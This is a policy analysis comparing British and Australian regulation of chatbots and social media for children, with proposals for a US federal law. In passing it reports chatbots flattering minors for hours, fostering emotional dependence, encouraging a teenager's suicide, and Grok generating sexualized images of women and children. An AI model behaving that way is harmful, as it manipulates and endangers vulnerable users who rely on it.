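Britain and Australia each have one regulator for both social media and chatbots. Ofcom, which started out regulating British broadcasting and telecoms, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, set up in 2015 to deal with online bullying of children, oversees industry codes and an age limit for social media. But neither country has a single rule for both products. British law still leaves out some chatbots, and Australia regulates companion chatbots through codes separate from its age limit.

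### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act requires companies to protect all users from illegal content and to keep children away from harmful material, such as posts that encourage suicide or eating disorders. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, dates the duties on illegal content to March 2025 and those on age checks to July 2025. The Act was written mainly for social networks and search engines. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is, or is part of, one of three kinds of service:

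- a user-to-user service, where people can share content with one another
- a search service, which searches more than one website or database
- a service that publishes pornographic images, video or audio

Britain's Online Safety Act probably covers Character.AI, because users publish characters there for other people to talk to. *Chatbots and the Online Safety Act* (2024), a summary of an earlier Ofcom letter by the law firm Gordons, lists user-created chatbots among the products in scope. The word "predominantly" in KOSA's definition makes its coverage of Character.AI doubtful, and the British definition has no equivalent.

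An app like Replika, in which each person talks privately to their own companion, falls outside the Act unless it lets users share content, searches the web or can generate pornography. If a 15-year-old told a character another user had made on Character.AI that she wanted to die, and it encouraged her, Ofcom could investigate what the company had done to protect children. Ofcom might have no power to act if a private companion gave her the same reply, even though she would be in the same danger.

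ChatGPT is harder to classify. MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* reports that Ofcom admitted in November 2025 that such chatbots occupy a gray area. ChatGPT can search the web, which should make it a search service at least some of the time. However, the Act may not cover everything that a regulated chatbot produces. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom's view that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet "are not generally in scope." The same reasoning could exclude text that ChatGPT writes without searching, which plausibly includes many of its replies to Adam Raine.

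DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the British government's July response to a public consultation, states that the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most. Even if the Act covers these services, it may not cover many of their replies.

The problem became public in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexualized images of women and children on X for weeks. Ofcom could investigate X, because the Act treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post. But the Act did not necessarily apply when the model produced the image. Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers over the image tool itself, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026).

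### New powers, but no chatbot rules yet

In February 2026 the government announced an amendment to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, as KEYT reported. Parliament passed two relevant laws at the end of April. Stephenson Harwood explains that both give ministers powers to make regulations, so neither imposes a duty on chatbot companies until ministers use those powers.

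The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content and to AI services that people use to commit certain serious offenses. This would help with abuse images but perhaps not with chatbot replies that encourage suicide. In England and Wales, encouraging suicide is a crime only if the person doing it intends that result, and it is hard to attribute intent to a model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood treats such replies as dangerous but legal. If so, the new power would not cover them.

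The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act could reach them indirectly. It lets ministers order a service to keep out children under a chosen age, limit their hours or restrict particular features. Ministers can also change the age, currently 13, at which children can consent to the use of their data, and could set a different age for chatbots than for social media.

In its July response the government promised to use these powers in several ways:

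- Chatbots that mainly offer sexual content will have to exclude under-18s, and other chatbots will not be able to offer minors sexual role-play.
- Chatbots will have to impose regular breaks on under-18s. An expert panel will advise on how long and how frequent they should be.
- The government will act against harmful mental health advice, and may bar children from certain chatbots if other measures fail.
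- Chatbots that businesses typically use for customer service will be exempt.

A compulsory break goes further than the reminders in California's SB 243 and the House KIDS Act, which a teenager can ignore. But the government has not promised a rule against flattery, and it has left the definition of a chatbot to the regulations, which it plans to introduce within a year of its July response. No chatbot regulations had been reported by December 8, 2026, so the gap for private companions was apparently still open more than two years after Ofcom's first letter on the subject.

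Britain moved faster on social media. Regulations laid before Parliament on December 8 will bar under-16s from holding accounts on certain platforms from May 26, 2027. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), a government press release, says that a platform is covered if users can view other people's content and it has either an infinite feed or persuasive features, such as visible likes, alongside prominent ways to interact with other users. The government has named 11 platforms it expects the limit to cover, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube but no chatbots. Ofcom will publish the final list in May.

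A standalone assistant such as ChatGPT has no posts from other users to view, so the age limit probably would not apply to it. A 15-year-old would lose Meta AI in Instagram along with her Instagram account. She could still use it in WhatsApp, which the government does not intend to include, unless Meta or a later chatbot rule prevented her. Like the old Act, the new definition relies on what users post, but this time the government has deliberately left chatbots for separate rules.

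### Australia's codes for companion chatbots

Australia regulated companion chatbots without a new statute. In July 2024 the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told the online industry to draft codes to protect children from pornography and other unsuitable material. She granted several extensions, and companies missed the original deadline of December 2024. eSafety reports that she raised concerns about the drafts and warned that she would write mandatory standards herself if the final versions were too weak. This gave companies a reason to offer more than they might have offered voluntarily.

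She registered three codes in June 2025 and six more on September 9. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* (2025), the second group took effect on March 9, 2026. These six codes apply to services including companion chatbots, other generative AI services, app stores, games and pornography sites. The chatbot rules started 20 months after the Commissioner's first instruction.

According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, a companion chatbot that can generate sexually explicit material or high-impact violence must either stop producing it or use age assurance to keep children from it. Companies must also provide crisis and mental health information (eSafety, 2026).

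The codes fit generated content better than the British Act does because they are based on the kind of material, not on who posted it. Explicit text can harm a child in the same way whether a stranger or a model wrote it, so a rule about it needs little adjustment for chatbots. But a rule about material can miss harm that develops over a long conversation. Nothing in Sewell Setzer's last exchange with his chatbot was explicit. A companion chatbot that blocked sexual content and displayed a crisis line could apparently still flatter a 13-year-old for hours, remember her secrets and discourage her from seeing friends.

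**Age checks.** Companies can choose how to check ages, as long as the method is accurate, robust, fair and reliable. They don't have to ask for government identification. Some of the checks became mandatory only on June 27, 2026. The codes are meant to work in layers. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) gives the example of a child who searches for pornography. She should not immediately see explicit images in the results, and if she clicks through to a site, that site must check her age as well. For chatbots, an app store could provide one layer and the chatbot company another.

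**Penalties.** A company that breaches a direction to comply with a code faces a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The regulator therefore normally orders a company to change its conduct before it faces the largest fines. The regulator looks for systemic failures, so one bad reply should not be enough for a case. This answers part of Governor Newsom's objection to California's AB 1064, which left no room for occasional failures. Children who get around the checks face no penalty.

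The British government claimed in its July response that it would be the first in the world to ban sexualized chatbots for under-18s. By then, Australia's codes had already been requiring companion chatbots to keep sexualized material from children for four months, although Britain plans to go further by excluding minors from some services altogether.

### Australia's under-16 limit

Since December 10, 2025, some social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law applies to services whose sole purpose, or a significant purpose, is online social interaction between users, so it does not cover a chatbot that people use alone. It might cover a companion service that added a busy social feed, because coverage depends on what a service does rather than what it is called.

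A 15-year-old in Australia may therefore use a companion chatbot that does not show her explicit material, but may not have an Instagram account. The table compares the rules in both countries as of December 8, 2026.

| Rule | What brings a service under it | Private companion chatbot | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Online Safety Act, as written | Content shared between users, web search or pornography | Only with one of these features | In force |
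| British chatbot measures announced in 2026 | A definition still to come in regulations | Expected to be covered | No chatbot regulations reported |
| British under-16 limit | Other users' content, plus an infinite feed or persuasive features | Not covered | Starts May 26, 2027 |
| Australian codes | For companions, the ability to generate restricted material | Covered | In force since March 9, 2026 |
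| Australian under-16 limit | Social interaction between users | Not covered | In force since December 10, 2025 |

The two Australian regimes share a regulator and some technology. Information Age's *Australians to face age checks on porn sites from March* (2025) predicted that pornography sites, search engines and social media would use similar age checks. A company that has bought an age estimation system for one purpose can reuse it for another, even if the minimum age is 16 for an Instagram account and 18 for explicit chat.

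### Enforcement so far

In October 2025, before the chatbot codes applied, Australia's regulator, eSafety, sent transparency notices to four companion chatbot companies, requiring them to explain how they protected children. Two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, reported that they had no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators, according to eSafety. American parents and researchers have struggled to get such basic facts, which Australia obtained with a power that was not specific to chatbots. The answers are good evidence that some companies were not ready to deal with a child in danger, though they do not show how often these apps harmed anyone.

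Ofcom opened two investigations of AI services in January 2026, one of them into X and Grok (Mondaq, *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*). The other is into whether Novi Ltd, which runs the companion service Joi.com, used effective age checks. Ofcom could pursue Novi under the Act's pornography rules, but those rules would not let it investigate whether the companion made users dependent. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

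Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service. Woodhouse reports that Ofcom has fined platforms over illegal content and pornography. As of early December, there were no prominent reports of either regulator fining a company for what a chatbot told a child.

The early results for social media are mixed. In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s. This shows that companies acted, but one child can have several accounts or open a new one, and the count doesn't measure well-being. In Britain, the chair of a House of Lords committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties began (Communications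 and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Nine months is a short time, but the finding is a reason not to assume that chatbots will become safe as soon as the Act covers them.

A shared regulator can also apply what it learns about one product to the other. In an Ofcom experiment with a mock social network, 95% of participants still had the default safety settings on at the end. People may behave differently on a real service, but the result gives some support to default limits on chatbots too, such as California's limits on what they remember.

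### Whether teenagers are switching to chatbots

An age limit on social media could push some teenagers toward chatbots, which remain open to them. Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson, warned that children would "simply move to smaller and potentially more harmful platforms" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*). She meant platforms in general, but the argument applies at least as well to companion apps.

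The British government has some evidence of how this might happen. It asked more than 300 families to try one of three restrictions for four weeks: 15 minutes a day on each social media app, no social media apps at all, or a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. Many teenagers reported better sleep and concentration, but some felt isolated from their friends. An always-available chatbot could appeal especially to those teenagers. The curfew had the least effect on teenagers' social lives, so a night-time limit may carry less of this risk than a ban.

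There is little direct evidence that teenagers are switching. Ofcom reported in November 2026 that 81% of British children aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of the children who used chatbots did so daily, and that 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to. Britain's age limit has not started, so these figures cannot measure its effect.

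They do provide a baseline. If chatbot use rises after May 2027, the age limit may not be the reason, since use was already growing. Researchers could compare 14- and 15-year-olds, who will lose their accounts, with 16- and 17-year-olds, who will keep them. If chatbot use for company rises much more in the younger group, displacement from social media would be a likely explanation. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, is funding independent studies of the age limit's effect on the mental health of tens of thousands of teenagers. Those studies would be more useful to chatbot regulators if they also covered companion chatbots.

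### Privacy and free expression

Age checks raise the same worry about adults' personal information as they do in the United States. The Australian regulator replies that companies must follow privacy law, but do not have to demand government identification or share users' data with the government. This is a reasonable answer to fears of state surveillance, but it is less reassuring about the companies themselves, because a companion app without safety staff may not protect users' selfies or identity documents well. The British government expects that many adults will not need a new age check on social media, for example because they have a credit card linked to their account, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026).

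The British debate has centered on virtual private networks (VPNs), which can help users avoid national age checks by hiding their location. Technology companies argued that checking the age of VPN users would compromise the privacy of millions of adults. The children's charity NSPCC also opposed a ban, because VPNs protect children's personal information. The government decided not to require age checks for VPNs for now. Its evidence suggests that VPNs may matter less than the debate implied. In a survey by the charity Internet Matters, 32% of children admitted bypassing an age check, most commonly by entering a false birthdate or borrowing an account. Better checks by the services would address both methods.

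Woodhouse notes that critics consider the Online Safety Act a threat to lawful speech, while others want it strengthened to deal with AI. Australia's codes restrict legal material, which Inman Grant calls "lawful but awful" in AAP's *Crackdown on 'lawful but awful' content to protect kids*. Her office replies that adults keep full access to legal adult content, though some must now prove their age. That does not fully address the concern about teenagers' access to lawful speech. A cautious company might block too much, as it might under KOSA's duty of care, and the codes' emphasis on systemic failures only partly reduces that incentive.

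American legislators cannot assume that similar rules would survive in their own courts. Australia's constitution protects political communication but contains no general right to free speech. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can quash regulations that ministers make under an Act, including the regulations Britain plans to use for its chatbot rules.

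## The arguments for one law and for separate laws

Britain and Australia each have one regulator for social media and chatbots, but separate rules for the two. American scholars, advocates and legislators disagree about whether Congress should go further, either by setting a common standard (one legal duty for both products) or by passing a single package (different rules in one bill). They mostly disagree on five questions: whether the two products have the same harmful features, whether it matters that a company's own model writes a chatbot's words, whether separate laws would leave gaps, whether Congress should settle age checks once for every service, and which route is quicker.

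### Whether the harmful features are the same

Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, makes the fullest case that likes on a social network and flattery from a chatbot exploit the same weakness in minors. Testifying to a Senate subcommittee for the American Psychological Association, he explained that the parts of the brain that drive cravings for attention and approval mature quickly at puberty, while the part that controls impulses does not finish developing until the mid-twenties. In January 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended regulating how companies design online platforms, according to EPIC's *In New Policy Statement, American Academy of Pediatrics Sounds Alarm* (2026).

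But two features that exploit the same weakness can still need different remedies. A company can hide a like count by changing what appears on the screen, but to make a chatbot flatter people less, it has to retrain or re-instruct the model and then test whether that worked. The table compares the main features.

| Social media | Closest chatbot feature | Does the same duty fit both? |
|---|---|---|
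| Push notifications | Messages the chatbot sends first | Yes: off by default for minors |
| Sponsored posts | Paid recommendations inside replies | Yes: label them, or ban them for minors |
| Usage data that only the company holds | Conversation logs | Yes: audits and access for researchers |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Replies that invite another message or delay a goodbye | Partly: a company can switch off autoplay, but it must train and test a model |
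| Personalized recommendations | Memory | Partly: minors could opt out of both, but memory also holds warning signs |
| Like counts | Sycophancy | No: a chatbot has no count to hide |
| Contact from strangers | Human-like personas | No: there is no stranger to block, so the rule must cover what the chatbot claims to be |

The social media duties that carry over unchanged to chatbots concern notifications, advertising and outside scrutiny. On outside scrutiny, Prinstein calls the principles of a bill on researchers' access to social media data "directly applicable" to AI in his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2025). The duties that don't carry over concern what a chatbot writes, which is also what the most serious allegations in the lawsuits are about. One set of detailed rules for both products would therefore be weakest where chatbots seem most dangerous. A general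 duty to prevent certain harms could still cover both.

Prinstein himself sees differences between social media and AI. Teenagers almost always know when they are on social media but may not notice when they are dealing with AI. Most parents use social media but had little experience with chatbots in 2025, though they have probably learned more since. Prinstein concludes that parental controls are not enough and that developers must make their chatbots less flattering, a requirement that would apply only to chatbots.

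The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) goes much further. In its August 2026 report, Ambrose charges that many chatbot bills are "simply transplanting ineffective social media approaches", namely age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. The charge fits the GUARD Act, which bans AI companions for minors and requires an age check for everyone. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the CHATBOT Act, which extends to older teenagers the parental consent rule that Congress wrote for children under 13.

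The charge doesn't fit every bill, since California's rule on excessive flattery and Senator Markey's limits on memory have no obvious model in social media law. Ambrose objects to rules on sycophancy for another reason, comparing them to complaints about social media algorithms. When Meta let users switch to a chronological feed in 2023, many preferred the personalized one, just as people tend to prefer flattering chatbots. But that preference seems a better argument for regulation than against it, since people prefer flattery even when the advice is bad.

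Ambrose also borrows from older rules where they work. The report recommends that chatbots disclose paid content, as influencers and search engines already must, and that apps and websites with age-restricted content check for a "child flag" on the user's device. A borrowed rule should therefore be judged by whether it fits the feature it would regulate, regardless of which law it came from.

### Whether it matters who writes the words

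Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, argues that social media law is a poor model for AI because the danger that parents fear on a social network usually comes from another person. Hinduja, a criminologist who co-directs the Cyberbullying Research Center, writes that child-safety policy has centered for thirty years on the question "Who is talking to your child?" When a teenager uses an assistant, no other person is talking to them. He doesn't conclude that assistants are harmless, and in a national survey that he and Justin Patchin published in 2026, nearly half of teenage chatbot users reported at least one harmful experience, a broad category that ranged from misinformation to the promotion of self-harm.

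CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), by researchers at New York University, makes a technical version of the argument. More than 20 states require age checks on websites where a substantial share of the material, typically a third, is pornographic. A regulator can apply that test to a site with a library of videos, but a chatbot writes each reply when someone asks, so there is nothing to count or screen in advance.

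The most important difference between social media and chatbots may be legal. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* explains that courts have dismissed many claims about "addictive" social media features because the claims were really about users' posts, for which Section 230 shields platforms from liability. A duty for social networks therefore has to avoid targeting what users write. Whether Section 230 covers chatbot replies is unsettled, though Public Knowledge thinks it does not. A duty for chatbots can address the replies directly, so a single clause for both would have to regulate what chatbots write while avoiding what users write.

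The best reply comes from Nonnecke (2026) of Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* starts from negligence law, under which a company must take reasonable care in designing any product. Lawsuits enforce that duty only after someone gets hurt, so for cars and consumer goods Congress added duties that apply beforehand. The same principle can cover chatbots and social networks without anyone first deciding who authored the content. Common Sense Media takes a similar view of liability in *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), which urges legislators to treat chatbots as "products, not people".

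But Congress regulated cars and consumer products in separate statutes with separate technical standards, so Nonnecke's examples support a shared principle better than a shared law. Nonnecke wants a duty for chatbots in addition to the one in KOSA.

Whether a company's product or its users write the content affects what care the company must take with children, but not whether it owes them care. OpenAI can test a model in thousands of simulated conversations before releasing it, while Instagram can't test posts that its users haven't written yet. A chatbot maker also has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than a social media company but may have a stronger free speech defense, though the ruling in Garcia's case left that question open. If Congress wrote one duty for both products, a successful challenge over chatbot replies could also endanger the rules on feeds, unless the law made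 the two parts severable.

### Whether separate laws would leave gaps

Chatbots and social media are merging. Fazlullah and colleagues warn that companies are quickly adding chatbots to the social media and gaming platforms that children use. AI assistants are also gaining social features. ChatGPT now has group chats for up to 20 people, and Hinduja reports that Denver's public schools blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2025–26, citing the risks of cyberbullying and cheating.

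Laws that sort whole products into categories work badly for products that combine a chatbot with social features. ChatGPT's group chats strengthen the argument that KOSA covers it as a messaging app, but probably not enough for the argument to succeed. A companion app might add a public feed where teenagers post their favorite conversations. KOSA covers an online platform only if it is "predominantly" a forum for users' content, so the feed could attract millions of teenagers without the company having any federal duty. If the feed grew until it dominated the app, KOSA would apply to the private chats too, although nothing about them had changed.

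Supporters of a common standard can fairly say that one duty for every service minors use would avoid this problem. Supporters of separate laws can answer that the problem comes from the definition. Markey's bill, for example, covers a chatbot on any service. The House put its rules in a single package but still left a gap, because its chatbot title exempts chat functions incidental to another service. Two statutes could cover the whole market if one applied to every feed and the other to every chatbot.

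Two separate laws would be harder to keep consistent than one. The Senate's chatbot bills already define a chatbot differently, and two different committees approved them. A shared set of definitions would help, and Congress could put it in either law.

Separate laws can also overlap. Senator Blackburn's March draft had one duty of care for online platforms and another for chatbot developers. ITIF's *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) warns that two duties, together with the draft's repeal of Section 230, could put smaller services out of business. On duplication alone, this supports a common standard, because a company with both a platform and a chatbot would then have one duty. ITIF would not welcome a common standard, because it considers each duty too vague on its own.

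### Whether to settle age checks once

Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died after using Character.AI, wants age verification strict enough to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, according to IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*. The psychologist Jean Twenge has urged lawmakers to set a minimum age of 16 for social media and of 16 or 18 for companion apps, Fox News reports. If Congress adopted either proposal, every company would need a way to tell which users are minors.

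The strongest argument for a shared method of determining age is that companies could collect less personal information. Hinduja points out that a phone or tablet already establishes who its user is at setup, and that Apple and Google have built tools that give an app an age range without a name or birthdate. He would make this signal the default and bar chatbot companies from collecting identity documents when it is available. Otherwise each company builds its own system, and a teenager's driver's license could end up in a dozen databases. Ambrose's optional child flag works in much the same way. Hinduja and Ambrose both favor a common age signal even though they oppose joining the laws.

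Critics worry that once the signal exists, every app could ask for it, including apps that have never needed to know anyone's age. ITIF warns that people may avoid useful chatbots if they fear that their private conversations could be linked to their real identity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that the records the CHATBOT Act would require would attract hackers, identity thieves and people looking for evidence in lawsuits. An age range from a device carries less of this risk than a passport scan, but it still shows the operators of a badly run app which users are children.

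Fazlullah and colleagues distinguish age checks by their purpose. Some determine which design features a user gets, some determine how a company may use data, and others determine whether the user can use the service at all. If a check mistakes a 30-year-old for a teenager and turns off her notifications, she loses little. If the check controls access to the service, the same mistake shuts her out until she proves her age. Congress could therefore settle how services learn a user's age while letting the required certainty depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

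Even a good age signal would miss some children. On a shared family tablet, it may give the parent's age. CSMaP notes that after states introduced age checks for pornography, some users hid their location or moved to sites that ignored the law. With chatbots, a teenager could use a foreign service or run an open model on a laptop, where there may be no safeguards. This is a good reason to bar minors only from the most dangerous products, because a teenager who gets a safer version of ChatGPT has less reason to leave than one who is shut out.

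California's laws show that a shared age signal does not require a common standard or a single legislative package. But the federal bills would first have to define "minor" the same way, because a company that received only "13 to 17" could not tell which rules apply to a 17-year-old.

### Which route is quicker

Parents and many senators believe that Congress waited too long on social media. Fazlullah and colleagues date the political turning point to September 2021, when former Facebook employee Frances Haugen revealed internal documents about harm to teenagers. Facebook was 17 years old by then, and Congress has still not passed a law on addictive social media. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other organizations wrote in *Letter to U.S. Senate Commerce Committee Chair Cruz and Ranking Member Cantwell*, hosted by the suicide-prevention group SAVE, that families had "waited far too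 long" for a vote on KOSA. Senator Cantwell applied the lesson to chatbots at a hearing, where she told witnesses that "it's time to step up" if AI is "way worse" than social media.

Their account of the history is right, and it counters Ambrose's advice not to rush, because legislators who wait for conclusive evidence may wait a decade. It is a reason to act soon on chatbots, but it doesn't show that Congress should address chatbots and social media in one law. If KOSA has been stalled since 2022, attaching chatbot rules to it could stall them too.

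The psychiatrist John Torous told a House committee that the country had missed an early chance to use social media to benefit mental health, but could still use AI to do so (Torous, 2025). He wants Congress to help companies share data securely with regulators and researchers. Either a joint bill or a separate AI bill could include this measure, and it would be useful whichever approach is better.

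One argument for a package is that congressional leaders have few days for floor debates, and each separate bill needs some of them. The House package was also the only measure with chatbot rules for minors that either chamber had passed by early December. After the election, senators were still looking for a large bill to carry online safety rules, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The NDAA is the annual defense policy bill, which Congress expected to take up before the session ends in January. As of early December, there were no reports that the senators had succeeded.

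**The case for separate bills.** A package can fail because of its most disputed part. A week before the House vote, Senator Blumenthal called the revised House version of KOSA "dead in the Senate", as MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported. The chatbot rules in the same package have gone no further since. ITIF argues that packaging KOSA with unrelated proposals hinders serious debate about it. Hinduja complains that Connecticut put chatbot provisions into a bill against "youth social media addiction". That title describes chatbots poorly, but this doesn't show the provisions are bad.

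Separate votes also let people support one measure while doubting another. The day Markey warned that KOSA could harm LGBTQ teenagers, the committee unanimously approved his chatbot bill, according to his office's statement, *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). AASA, the school superintendents' association, had endorsed KOSA but was withholding its endorsement of the CHATBOT Act until a floor vote, according to its article *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2026), which also attributes KOSA's failure in the House in 2024 to Meta's lobbying. Separate bills may divide the industry, as they did in California, where OpenAI backed the chatbot bill while Meta criticized new limits on feeds.

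The CHATBOT Act went from introduction to committee approval in 99 days, and the GUARD Act took about six months. Both moved quickly compared with KOSA, but KOSA's history shows that committee approval is little guarantee of passage. No route had produced a federal law by early December, so the evidence on speed is limited. It slightly favors separate bills, if Senate leaders are willing to schedule votes on them.

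Technical change is a better reason to keep chatbot rules separate from a slow-moving bill, though a law can also be written to allow for change. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (2026), from Senator Curtis's office, says the SAFE KIDS Act would require companies to assess risks to children before launching a chatbot, before each major update and every year. The assessments would therefore keep up with the product without a change to the duty itself.

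### A shared duty with separate technical rules

A middle position would apply one duty of care and one system of enforcement to both feeds and chatbots, but set different technical rules for each. Some child-safety groups are already close to this position. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026) wants Congress to pass KOSA along with two chatbot bills. In a separate statement, it asks Congress to let the FTC set baseline safety standards for AI, which state attorneys general could also enforce.

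A bill of this kind might contain the following clauses:

1. Any online service that minors are likely to use must take reasonable care that its design, including the way a model generates replies, does not contribute to a list of foreseeable harms. The list would be KOSA's, plus emotional dependence and sexual role-play.
2. Every part of the law uses the same age, under 18, and the same test of what a company knows about its users.
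3. Any feed, on any service, must have autoplay, night-time notifications and contact from strangers turned off by default for minors.
4. Any chatbot, on any service, must follow a crisis protocol, admit to being an AI, never discourage a child from confiding in a trusted adult, and pass tests that include long conversations. Limits on memory do not apply to information needed for safety.
5. The FTC reviews the technical rules every two years. Following them is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the matter.
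6. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the whole law, and independent researchers get protected access to data.
7. Services rely on an age signal from the device where one exists and may not demand identity documents for ordinary use.
8. States may pass stricter laws. If a court strikes down one part, the others remain in force.

Clause 5 would probably be the hardest to negotiate. Companies would want compliance with the technical rules to fully protect them from liability, because "reasonable care" gives an engineer little guidance. Parents would object that a company could then follow a two-year-old checklist while its newest model harmed children in a way the checklist didn't cover. Treating compliance as evidence of reasonable care gives each side part of what it wants.

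ITIF would still object to the duty itself, because it expects vague language to produce lawsuits and excessive caution. On the worry about small companies, Nonnecke notes that courts judge reasonableness in context, so a start-up is unlikely to face the same demands as OpenAI. That helps a start-up win in court, but it would still have to pay for its defense. An exemption for small companies, like the one from California's audits, would leave many companion apps uncovered. A cheaper standard test, which the FTC could publish and any company could run, seems a better solution.

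Free-speech groups would challenge the first clause in court because it applies to a chatbot's words. The eighth clause would limit the damage if they won, but it wouldn't prevent the lawsuit. In criticizing the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems, Public Knowledge points out that someone who publishes an open model has little control over what others build with it. The duty should therefore fall on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, and on the model's developer only for what the developer controls.

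Hinduja would probably accept most of the chatbot rules, since several resemble his own proposals, but he wants companion chatbots in a separate category with the strongest protections. He would define that category by how a company builds and sells a product. But he also says that the type of product had very little to do with Adam Raine's death, and that the law should cover what a system does far into a conversation. The fourth clause follows this second view. Congress could set stricter defaults for companions and still apply the basic rules to assistants.

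Parents' groups would object that families could not sue under the new law, although they could still bring claims under state law. Many would also object to the delay. Fairplay, which works closely with bereaved parents, wants a strong KOSA with a duty of care passed this year, and a new draft would mean starting again in January. Markey's concern about KOSA would grow, because both the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the duty. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the states enforce only the technical rules, but then a state that found a new danger in a chatbot would have to pass its own law or wait for the FTC to act.
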